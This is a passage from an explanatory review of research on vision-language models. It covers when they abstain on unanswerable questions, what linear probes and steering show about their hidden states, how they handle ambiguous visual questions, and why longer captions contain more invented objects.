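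Their main score rewards a model only if it both answers and abstains in the right places:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 out of 1. The researchers then told the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

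| Model | Abstention recall | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

For the four larger models, abstention recall rose by 28 to 53 percentage points, while false abstention rose by no more than three. A general increase in abstention can't explain that pattern, so the models must have had some information about which cases were undecidable. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, also abstained on a quarter of the answerable cases, so the instruction did make it more likely to abstain in general.

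The rates without the instruction probably understate how readily these models abstain in ordinary use, because the standard prompt described the model as part of a robot, said efficiency was critical and told it to "provide your final answer". A person who sees a seesaw video stop early might also reasonably predict which side will tip rather than abstain. Models abstained much more often when the question itself was impossible than when the video stopped early. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct abstained on 11.6% of the videos that stopped early and on 82.3% of the matching full videos with an impossible question.

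### Reading a hidden state with a linear probe

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last hidden state of the prompt. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train these weights without changing the VLM. If the totals are mostly higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, the hidden state contains information about answerability.

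He and Chen used an especially simple probe. They averaged the hidden states for the answerable training questions and for the unanswerable ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. With *h* for a new hidden state, *c* for the midpoint between the averages, *d* for the direction (scaled to length one) and σ for the typical spread of the training questions, the score is

z = (h − c) · d / σ

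A positive score marks the question as answerable. AUROC, a standard measure of such scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing gives 50%.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B in judgement mode, the direction from layer 31 gave an AUROC of 91.95% on 326 questions that the researchers had not used to find it. When they applied the same direction to hidden states from direct mode, in which the prompt contained no hint, the AUROC was 90.01%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 94.51% and 93.98%. So the information is present even without a hint, and the same direction detects it in both modes. It must come from the question and photograph together, since probes given only one of them did no better than chance on VAD-R.

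The information is also present at the end of the calculation, in the scores that the models give to every possible first word of the answer. He and Chen trained another classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using these scores. On the test questions, its AUROC was 90.71% for the 3B model and 95.82% for the 7B model, although the word with the highest score usually began an answer.

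But the first-word classifier for the 3B model did little better than chance on other benchmarks. Its AUROC fell to 57.07% on TUBench, which includes geometry, code and tables, and to 55.55% on UNK-VQA. It had apparently learned to recognise the gaps common in VAD-R, such as tiny or hidden details, rather than missing evidence in general.

Pramono and colleagues found better transfer between their own sets of cases. A probe trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states for the wall videos distinguished proper from impossible questions about the same full videos, with an AUROC of 91.3%. A probe that only detected walls couldn't have done this. Other combinations scored as low as 57.3%, and all the figures are raised because the team reported the best of 37 layers for each combination. The results hardly changed on average when they used only undecidable cases that the model had answered anyway, so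 the information was present in those cases too.

### Signs that an answer ignores the image

A model may also have an internal sign that its answer doesn't depend on the image. *Mirage Probes* looked for one in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B by running each question with and without its image. It labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same response both times, and "non-mirage-like" if the model pointed out that the image was missing when run without it. Unclear cases were left out. To keep the topic from giving away the label, the study paired reworded versions of the same question that had received different labels.

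Probes then predicted the label from hidden states that the model produced with the image. On VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, they were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%, respectively. For Qwen on the other two benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes were right only about 57% of the time.

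Accuracy on VQA-RAD rose to 96% or more when the probe received the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. This is less impressive than it looks because the probe can largely reconstruct the labels from that difference. The researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the responses with and without the image.

The paper proposes that mirages have two causes. With a "spurious image", the model represents visual content that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. With "textual bias", it answers from the wording of the question without representing any picture. To estimate how much the wording helps, the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer *a* given the question *Q* with its probability after a nearly empty prompt, "What is the answer?":

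log p(a | Q) − log p(a | empty prompt)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the wording of the questions made the correct answer considerably more likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less likely, yet mirages were common. The researchers conclude that the mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images, while the other benchmarks have a mixture, which would make them harder for a single probe.

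That evidence is indirect, and the paper presents the two causes as a hypothesis. If mixed causes were the problem, sorting the questions by whether a person would need the image might have helped, but probes trained on the sorted questions were still right only 58% to 61% of the time. If spurious images do occur, the model would fail to register that evidence is missing because its hidden states would contain evidence of the wrong kind.

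### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Having a model abstain whenever it gives its own answer a low probability would avoid the need for probes, but this can fail because a model can be confident about a guess. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) tested confidence and several other signals on 2,000 questions from UNK-VQA, using InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023. Confidence had an AUROC of 53.9%, and probes of the model's internal representations had AUROCs of 51% to 53%.

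The team also covered the part of each image most relevant to the question. This lowered the model's confidence in its original answer by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 when they covered a random area of the same size. So the model was using the relevant part of the image, but the size of the drop predicted whether the question was answerable no better than chance (50.0%). A model can rely heavily on seeing a milk carton even when it is guessing at a hidden expiry date. However, the team's software found a region to cover in only 54.7% of cases, which would have weakened the signal.

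These results don't directly contradict He and Chen's, because Kim and colleagues studied an older model and didn't probe the late hidden states where He and Chen found their signal. But the model's age can't fully explain the difference, since the classifier for Qwen2.5-VL-3B did almost as badly on UNK-VQA.

Confidence is an imperfect guide even to whether an answer is correct. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's confidence can change greatly while its answer stays exactly the same, so confidence can fail independently of the answer.

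### Does the information affect the answer?

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the last layer's states for the objects, but replacing those states didn't affect the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the states changed the prediction, although probes could recover little about the count. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar result for a text model. A probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but removing what it had found changed the model's output in only three cases.

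The same gap between hidden states and answers occurs when the image does contain the answer. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model on a set of rendered scenes with misleading cues. A probe of the model's hidden states identified the closer of two objects in 99.0% of the scenes, while the model answered correctly in 42.8%.

One of He and Chen's training experiments suggests that strengthening the internal signal isn't enough. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B so that its hidden states in direct mode scored the same along the answerability direction as those in judgement mode. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain was 77.33%, compared with 76.67% after otherwise similar training. Their main method, Rep2Act, instead trains the model to write down its decision before answering.

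Pramono and colleagues tested the effect of the signal more directly by changing the hidden states while the model was writing, which researchers call steering. They took the direction *v* from the average state for answerable cases to the average for undecidable ones, and added a multiple of it to each hidden state in one layer:

h → h + αv

When the instruction permitted "I don't know", adding the direction made Qwen3-VL-8B abstain on 54% of answerable cases, up from 11%. Subtracting it reduced abstentions on undecidable cases from 67% to 32%. The direction can therefore affect whether the model abstains. Under the standard prompt, however, adding it raised abstentions only from 0% to 1%. The team concludes that this prompt prevents the signal from affecting the answer.

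That explanation doesn't fit every model. Even under the standard prompt, abstention on answerable cases rose from 13% to 50% in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B and from 3% to 17% in Gemma 4 E4B. The effect also depended on which videos the direction came from. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a direction from the wall videos raised abstention on the answerable versions of the cut-off videos from 18% to 90%, but a direction from the cut-off videos had almost no effect on the wall set.

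Steering can show that a direction causes abstention, but not that the model normally uses that direction to judge evidence. In the text models that *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested, strong steering raised abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones, so the models declined almost every question whether or not it could be answered.

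Reasoning models sometimes answer a question even when their written reasoning contains doubt. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unwarranted answers from each of several models and found doubt in 17% to 24% of the reasoning models' written reasoning. Doubt was most common in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, yet that version abstained on fewer undecidable cases than the version without reasoning (29% against 38%). The unwarranted answers relied on something the video didn't show in 87% to 99% of cases.

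## Why do models pick one reading of an ambiguous question?

An ambiguous question, unlike an unanswerable one, can have several correct answers in the image, but the user wants only one of them. Training that favours answering over abstaining also favours giving one of these answers straight away, which VLMs usually do.

Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, give the example "What shape is this furniture?", asked about a room with several sofas, tables and desks. Suppose the coffee table in the middle is round, but the user means the rectangular desk. A model could respond in four ways:

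- It could pick one piece silently: "It is round."
- It could infer the piece from context and name it: "The coffee table is round." This works well if one piece dominates the picture.
- It could list the candidates: "The coffee table is round and the desk is rectangular." This becomes tedious in a room with ten pieces.
- It could ask: "Which piece do you mean?"

The silent answer is true of the coffee table, so it isn't strictly a hallucination. But the user takes "it" to mean the desk, and ends up with the same false belief as if the model had invented the shape. Comparing the answer with the image won't reveal the error, because something in the room is round. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could cause harm. A blind person photographs two bottles, asks "What is the cleaning product?" and washes the dishes with window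 cleaner instead of dish soap. Naming the object, as in the second response, gives the user a chance to notice the mix-up.

### Large and central objects

*RAcQUEt* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) contains 500 ambiguous questions about COCO photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture of three buses. It excludes photographs in which one candidate stands out. Four people each answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their responses acknowledged the ambiguity, about half by asking which object was meant and half by listing possible answers. GPT-4o acknowledged it in 43.3% of its responses, the highest rate among the eight models tested, and the models almost never asked which object was meant. More than 79% of the time, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat gave a single answer without indicating which object they meant.

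When GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D described only one object, they chose the largest or most central one about 77% of the time, compared with 45% to 52% for random choice. The researchers then asked "What is the person wearing?" about 45 generated images, each showing two people of similar size, equally far from the centre. GPT-4o and Molmo described both people in all but one case, while LLaVA still usually described one. The GPT-4o and Molmo results fit the idea that prominence in the picture determines which reading a model picks, although the generated scenes were also simpler than the photographs.

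When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o mentioned several candidates in 69% of its responses. Yet none of the three models acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers.

### ClearVQA: training a model to ask

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built a benchmark called ClearVQA by making clear questions vaguer, so they knew what each "user" meant. It covers three kinds of ambiguity:

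- In referential ambiguity, a word could refer to several things, as when "them" replaces "these umbrellas".
- In intent underspecification, the question leaves out what the user wants to know. "Why would we suspect that these bears are male and female?" becomes "Why would we suspect these bears are different?"
- In spelling ambiguity, a typing error changes the meaning, such as "beers" for "bears".

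GPT-4 wrote the vague questions and matching clarifying questions, such as "Are you referring to these colorful umbrellas in the picture?" It also played the user, who could reply only yes or no.

The team trained LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs, along with clear questions paired with direct answers. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous and a direct answer when it was clear. GPT-4V and GPT-4o received no such training, but they were prompted to ask for clarification if a question seemed ambiguous.

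The test had equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, so how often each model asked for clarification of a clear question can be calculated from its published precision and recall. The last column is the model's rate of asking on ambiguous questions minus its rate on clear ones, so a model that always asks scores zero. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses this difference to measure selectivity in text models.

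| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 33.2% | 4.6% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 18.5% | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B after instruction tuning | 45.5% | 3.8% | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B after DPO as well | 54.1% | 3.5% | 50.6 |

Asking for clarification also improved the answers. On the ambiguous questions, the fully trained 13B model scored 31.6 when it had to answer directly and 37.9 when it could ask. It scored only 33.3 when given a caption of the image instead of the exchange, so most of the gain came from learning what the user meant. On 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for an older dataset, the model asked less often (41.3% of the time), and asking raised its score from 35.3 to 39.7.

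Some of ClearVQA's questions may not be ambiguous. For *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) had an annotator recheck 1,928 of the dataset's referential questions against their images. The annotator judged 51.6% ambiguous and 32.8% clear, and the rest were uncertain or of poor quality. The table may therefore understate how often models were right to answer directly.

### AQuA: four levels of ambiguity

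In ClearVQA, a model either answers a question or asks for clarification. AQuA, a dataset by Jang and Kim, also includes two intermediate responses. Jang and Kim sorted COCO photographs mainly by the number of prominent objects and had GPT-5 write a question and a suitable response for each one.

| Level | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "What food is on the baking tray?", with one tray | Answer directly |
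| 1 | "What toppings are on this?", with one prominent hot dog | Say what "this" means, then answer |
| 2 | "What is this player doing right now?", with two players | Describe both |
| 3 | "What shape is this furniture?", with many pieces | Ask which one |

The next table shows how often models gave the suitable kind of response, whether or not its details were correct. "Options explained" means the prompt described the four strategies.

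| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5, options explained | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, options explained | 99.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on AQuA | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |

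The level 1 scores understate how well the models understood the question. An answer that simply lists the toppings shows understanding, but the grading requires it to name the hot dog first. Levels 2 and 3 are more informative, and GPT-5 nearly always gave a single answer at those levels. It can produce the other responses, since it wrote them for the dataset when Jang and Kim told it to. A judge model also rated 98.4% of GPT-5's answers as faithful to the image, which shows that an accuracy check can miss when a model has chosen one reading without saying so.

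According to Jang and Kim, the small Qwen model tends to say that the answer could be A, B or C whenever it is unsure, whatever the level, so its 33.3% at level 2 isn't a sign of skill.

Jang and Kim trained that model first on AQuA's example responses and then with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scored the model's own answers. An answer that used the right strategy earned one point, or 0.7 if it contained a factual error. An answer that used the wrong strategy earned nothing, even if every detail was true. The model learned when to list possible answers and when to ask for clarification, but the share of its answers that were faithful to the image rose only from 79.9% to 81.1%.

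The training and test questions came from the same process, so the model may have learned cues in their wording. Riedler and colleagues found that a classifier that never saw the images could separate AQuA's level 2 questions from those at levels 0 and 1 with 83.7% accuracy. The trained model also did well on photographs from another collection, but Jang and Kim generated the questions about those photographs in the same way.

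People don't always agree on the right response either. When annotators chose between answering, listing and asking, they agreed on 98 of 100 questions at levels 0 and 1 but 64 of 100 at levels 2 and 3. When there were three or four candidates, some annotators preferred to list them and others preferred to ask a question.

### AmbiSteer: changing the response without retraining

Riedler and colleagues changed the models' hidden states during generation without changing their weights, using the same kind of steering that Pramono and colleagues used for abstention. Their method, AmbiSteer, has three steps.

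1. The researchers show a model an image, a question and two possible responses labelled A and B. One response asks or lists, and the other picks a single reading. They record the hidden states when the text ends with the letter of the first response and when it ends with the letter of the second, and use the average difference as the steering direction.
2. A linear classifier reads a hidden state from Qwen3-VL-8B at the end of the prompt and predicts whether the question is ambiguous. It was right on 77.2% of ClearVQA's test questions and 93.8% of AQuA's.
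3. While the model writes, the software adds the direction in five layers if the classifier predicts ambiguity, which encourages asking or listing. Otherwise it subtracts the direction, which discourages both.

The model is also prompted to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous on ClearVQA and to list the candidates on AQuA, so AmbiSteer doesn't determine which of the two responses the model gives.

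Riedler and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Steering without the prompt had little effect on ClearVQA, where every model asked for clarification on fewer than 20% of the ambiguous questions. Combining the prompt with steering that always encouraged asking or listing had a much larger effect, but it affected clear questions too. Averaged over the models and both datasets, it produced the encouraged behaviour on 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones. When the classifier chose the steering direction, those rates were 73.6% and 17.0%.

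| Method | Suitable responses, ClearVQA | Suitable responses, AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Prompt and constant steering | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| AmbiSteer | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| AmbiSteer with the correct labels | 92.0% | 83.3% |

Half of the test questions were clear, so a model that always answered directly would score 50%, and prompting alone did only modestly better. The last row uses human labels instead of the classifier's predictions. This makes a large difference on ClearVQA, where the main obstacle is recognising ambiguity. On AQuA, the models often failed to list the candidates even when the classifier was right.

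Listing several candidates also gives a model more chances to make factual errors. A human annotator checked AmbiSteer's answers to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions for each model. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 of the answers listed several candidates accurately, and another 9 to 16 listed several but included factual errors.

### When is it better to answer at once?

A clarifying question costs the user a turn, and many ambiguities are harmless. If every bus in the photograph is red, it doesn't matter which one the user means. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is the intended reading, *w* the cost of a wrong reading and *t* the cost of an extra turn. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

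(1 − p) × w > t.

If the model's best guess is right 90% of the time, asking the user to clarify is better than guessing only when a wrong reading would be more than ten times as bad as an extra turn. That is easily true if the model might confuse two pill bottles, but seldom if it might confuse two kites.

Ambiguity about which object a question refers to may also be uncommon. Chen and colleagues checked 4,440 questions from VizWiz and a general VQA dataset and found it in 165, or 3.7%. At that rate, about 37 of every 1,000 questions would be ambiguous. With AmbiSteer's average rates, a model would respond usefully to 27 of those, but it would also needlessly ask for clarification or list possibilities on 164 of the clear questions. The LLaVA model trained on ClearVQA would ask 20 useful clarifying questions and 34 needless ones. AmbiSteer could give fewer needless responses in practice,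 because many of the clear questions in its tests used vague words such as "this".

The 3.7% doesn't include everything users leave out. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) collected 653 underspecified questions with images from Korean online communities. Rewriting them to state the missing information raised models' scores by up to 22 points. Models did worse on the original questions even with web search than on the rewritten ones without it. The researchers selected these questions from 86,000 candidates, so the results show how much missing information can lower scores, not how common it is.

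Sometimes the information needed to answer a question isn't in the image. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year. The season may be obvious, but the answer also depends on the hemisphere. A model could help a little by listing both possibilities, but it would need to ask for the location to settle the question.

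Models that look for ambiguity can find too much of it. When Chen and colleagues asked models to classify questions, of which a little under half were ambiguous, Molmo-7B called 99.5% of them ambiguous and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 79.1%. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 69.6%. Training data can cause the same problem. *CLUE* (2026) points out that every example in a dataset called InViG includes at least one round of dialogue, so a model trained on it asks even when the instruction is clear. Similarly, instruction data in which every question has an answer teaches models to answer even when they shouldn't. To prevent unnecessary questions, Cao and colleagues train one component on a mixture of cases to decide whether to ask, and another to write the question.

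A model can also waste turns by asking questions until it is certain of the meaning. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for text models, K2-Think V2 often reached the right interpretation but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative.

Studies of text assistants also suggest that users have limited patience for questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question, although some of the requests had been chosen because a direct answer might be enough. In one study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten participants directly answered an assistant's clarifying questions. Others said they hadn't always noticed the questions or thought them essential. Nearly everyone had replied to the questions from an earlier version of the assistant, so how an assistant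 presents its questions matters.

Clarifying questions can make people less careful about checking the answers they get. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a text assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat, and half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a budget. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged, especially when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The same trust could be risky with images, because Jang and Kim's trained Qwen model learned to ask the right questions but still made factual errors in 19% of its responses.

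## Do more detailed answers contain more invented content?

They usually do, but this can mean three different things:

- Longer answers contain more errors in total.
- Later statements in an answer are more likely to be false than earlier ones.
- Asking for detail lowers a model's accuracy per statement.

The claim about totals follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each statement in a caption has a 97% chance of being true, regardless of its position or the caption's length, and errors are independent. A caption with *n* statements then contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

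| Statements in the caption | Captions with an error | Errors per caption | Statements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.15 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.30 | 3% |
| 20 | 46% | 0.60 | 3% |
| 40 | 70% | 1.20 | 3% |

This model is as accurate in its fortieth statement as in its first, yet most of its longest captions contain an error. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in captions of difficult photographs, fewer captions contain an error, but the average number of errors per caption stays the same.

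If the first five statements are 97% accurate and every later one is 90% accurate, a caption of 20 statements would contain an error 82% of the time, and on average 8.3% of its statements would be false. Stopping after five would make the caption more accurate. But a request for detail could also lower accuracy from the first sentence, for example if the model guesses a car's make instead of just calling it a car. In that case, stopping early wouldn't make the remaining statements more reliable.

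CHAIR-S rises with answer length even when the share of mentioned objects that are invented stays the same. CHAIR-I measures that share, so it is the better score for testing the other two claims.

### Short and long captions

In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked two VLMs from 2023 for short and detailed captions of COCO photographs, using two wordings of each request. The table gives the results for both wordings.

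| Model | Caption requested | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Short | 2.4%, 5.0% | 3.1%, 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP | Detailed | 27.0%, 25.8% | 60.9%, 59.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Short | 22.8%, 23.0% | 60.6%, 61.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Detailed | 26.0%, 24.3% | 71.4%, 66.3% |

InstructBLIP's increase is far larger than mentioning more objects would produce by itself. Even if 5% of the objects it mentioned were invented, a caption would need about 18 objects to have a 60% chance of including an invented one. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) counted about eight objects per caption when InstructBLIP described other photographs in detail. InstructBLIP therefore seems to invent a much larger share of the objects it mentions when asked for detail. In its description of a photograph of a lone skier, it added a snowboarder doing a trick, a group of cheering spectators and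 a chairlift.

mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR-I hardly changed, because it was already high for the short captions. One possible reason is that those captions weren't very short. If CHAIR-I pools the objects from all captions, as in its original definition, the two scores imply that mPLUG-Owl named more than 2.6 objects per "short" caption on average.

Zhai and colleagues had already shown that caption length can distort comparisons between models. On a standard CHAIR test, InstructBLIP seemed almost free of hallucinations, but its captions averaged 2.3 words. They then asked four models for detailed captions of 100 photographs from Visual Genome, which has much denser labels than COCO. GPT-4 extracted the objects from each caption and compared them with the labels.

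| Model | Standard test: words | Standard test: CHAIR-I | Detailed captions: words | Detailed captions: CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 2.3 | 1.7% | 108.4 | 22.3% |
| LLaVA 7B | 42.5 | 9.1% | 92.3 | 19.7% |
| LLaVA 13B | 90.2 | 18.4% | 108.0 | 23.8% |
| Shikra 7B | 91.2 | 16.6% | 109.4 | 24.4% |

The two tests used different photographs and different ways of counting, so the table can't show exactly how much each model worsened. But most of the difference between the models disappeared once their captions had similar lengths. Shikra had the highest CHAIR-I for detailed captions even though it was the best of the four on POPE's yes-or-no questions, so accuracy on short questions about objects is a poor guide to accuracy in a long description.

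However, length alone doesn't determine the share of objects that are invented. Zhai and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA 7B trained on different instruction data, one that wrote captions of about 110 words and one that wrote about 297. The share of named objects that were invented (CHAIR-I) was 25.3% for the shorter captions and 23.3% for the longer ones. The longer captions named almost twice as many objects, so they contained more inventions, about 4.2 per caption compared with 2.4, but each object was no more likely to be invented. These figures assume that the paper swapped the headings of its two CHAIR scores in this comparison, as it appears to have done. The training data differed in more than length, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of detail.

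Higher image resolution also reduced invented content. When Zhai and colleagues raised the resolution for LLaVA 13B from 112 to 336 pixels per side, CHAIR-I fell from 21.7% to 16.0%, while the captions stayed at about 110 words and nine objects. This suggests that requesting detail causes more invention when the model can't make out that much detail in the image.

Like Yue and colleagues in their work on the end-of-sequence token, the team blames training captions that mention objects the model can't perceive. Because the model can't connect the names of those objects with anything in the picture, it learns which words they tend to appear with. For example, it might learn to mention a chair after a table.

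Zhai and colleagues used this explanation to build a way of controlling how much a model guesses. They first ran an object detector on COCO photographs to separate the labelled objects it could find from those it missed. GPT-4 wrote one set of captions using only the detected objects. The other set consisted of LLaVA's original training captions, which also mention undetected ones. The team then left the VLM unchanged and trained a single additional layer, *W*, which adjusts the vector *e* from which the model computes its next word:

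e′ = e + εWe

During training, ε was −1 for captions with only detected objects and +1 for the others. A user can later choose any value in between. Moving ε from +1 to −1 lowered CHAIR-I for LLaVA 7B from 26.6% to 20.9%, while the captions grew from 109 to 134 words. The share of labelled objects they mentioned stayed at about a third. The captions became both longer and more accurate, so length alone does not determine how much a model invents.

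### Why inventions tend to come late

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, studied where in a caption the invented objects appear. They gave each object a position score:

position score = position of the object in the answer ÷ length of the answer

One study examined captions that LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 wrote for 500 COCO photographs, and found that invented objects appeared disproportionately late for all three models. It scored each object's position as a fraction of the caption's length, so an object named at token 80 of a 100-token caption scored 0.8. This score alone separated invented from real objects with an AUROC of about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

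A common explanation is that errors accumulate, because a mistake or a growing uncertainty affects every later word. Zheng and colleagues suspected that length was standing in for something else and changed the context in two ways, using 50 photographs:

- They cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of its original area, and labelled the cropped version by hand.
- They kept the whole photograph but put two sentences describing it in the prompt, then asked the model for other details.

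Both changes made invented content appear earlier. In a related test, the researchers put zero, one or two descriptive sentences in the prompt and used filler to bring each prompt to four sentences. Invented content appeared earlier when the prompt had more descriptive sentences.

These results make more sense if a model starts inventing when it runs out of things it can recognise than if inventions depend only on how much text it has produced. A cropped photograph contains fewer objects to describe, and a prompt that already mentions the sofa and the dog leaves less to add.

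However, the researchers kept the prompts similar in length but don't report the lengths of the answers. The position score is relative, so it can fall because an answer is longer, even if the invented object appears at the same point. An invented chair at token 60 scores 0.6 in a 100-token answer and 0.5 in a 120-token one. The requests also differed, because the prompts with descriptive sentences asked for "any other details", which directs the model from the start to things that are smaller and harder to get right.

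### Coherence and completeness

Zheng and colleagues propose that two pressures lead a model to invent objects. One is completeness, the pressure to give a thorough and well-formed answer. When a model has described everything it recognises but the description still seems unfinished, it adds something plausible.

The team gave the models five different prompts for each photograph and checked whether the same invented objects came back. On average, about 70% of the invented objects appeared under at least two prompts. A model therefore tends to invent the same objects for a given photograph however the request is worded, rather than making random errors.

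Coherence is the pressure to stay consistent with the earlier text without repeating it. The researchers argue that consistency keeps the model's attention on the parts of the image it has already described, while avoiding repetition shifts that attention elsewhere. If there is nothing new to describe, the attention spreads over the image and the model names an object that isn't there.

Attention means the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The team recorded the weights on the image when a model named each object, then measured how similar these patterns were within a caption. The patterns for real objects tended to be focused and different from each other, as expected if the model used the part of the image showing the dog for "dog" and the part showing the sofa for "sofa". Invented objects produced more diffuse patterns that resembled each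 other.

This fits the coherence account but doesn't prove it. A model's attention might be diffuse simply because there is no chair to focus on, whatever the reason it wrote "chair". A more direct test would vary the pressure to avoid repetition while keeping the picture, the request and the remaining content the same, but the study didn't include one. The evidence for completeness is better because the researchers varied how much was left to describe, but the same result could occur if the remaining objects were small and hard to see.

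Zheng and colleagues used HalTrapper, a three-step method that needs no further training, to test whether their account was useful in practice.

1. The model writes a caption. The software then replaces the end-of-sequence token with the words "There is also", which forces the model to name another object after it has finished. That object is often invented. Objects in the caption with a similar attention pattern become suspects.
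2. The software asks the model to imagine what might lie outside the frame in each of eight directions and to explain why. Objects that the model imagines, but doesn't cite as visible in its explanations, also become suspects.
3. The model writes the caption again. At each step, the software computes the scores for the next word twice, once normally and once with the list of suspects inserted after the image. It then combines them:

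new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score with suspects

The team set α to 1. Suppose "chair" has a normal score of 5, which rises to 7 when "chair" is on the list. Its new score is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. If "lamp" scores 4 both times, it stays at 4 and now ranks above "chair". In one caption of a museum clock, LLaVA had added a chair and a bottle near the end. HalTrapper flagged both as suspects, and the new caption left them out.

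With greedy decoding, HalTrapper reduced CHAIR-I for LLaVA-1.5 7B from 14.6% to 11.9% and CHAIR-S from 52.2% to 41.6%. The average length (100.8 before and 100.0 after) and the share of real objects mentioned (80.3% and 80.1%) hardly changed. Like the HallE-Control results, this shows that a model can invent less without giving less detail. The attention patterns also identified inventions better than position did, with an AUROC of 76% to 82%. But these patterns could predict inventions without causing them, so HalTrapper's success only indirectly supports the proposed pressures.

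### Does the model rely more on its own text?

Another possible reason for content invented late in an answer is that a model relies less on the image as its own text grows. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, looked for signs of this in very detailed captions by LLaVA-NeXT. GPT-4 picked out objects that might be invented, and people checked them against the photographs.

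The researchers then tried several ways of detecting invented objects automatically. One used the probability the model gave the object's name. Another had the model write 40 captions of the same photograph and counted how many mentioned the object. Neither could distinguish invented objects from real ones after about the 192nd token, because by then the model gave both about the same probability and mentioned both about as consistently.

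The team got better results by showing the same model the photograph without the caption and asking "Is there a … in the photo?" for each object.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the object's name | 57.5% |
| Separate object detector | 61.5% |
| Agreement across 40 captions | 73.5% |
| Asking about each object separately | 81.4% |

So the model often had some information that an object was absent even when its caption included that object. The PVFH-Bench results on false premises showed the same gap.

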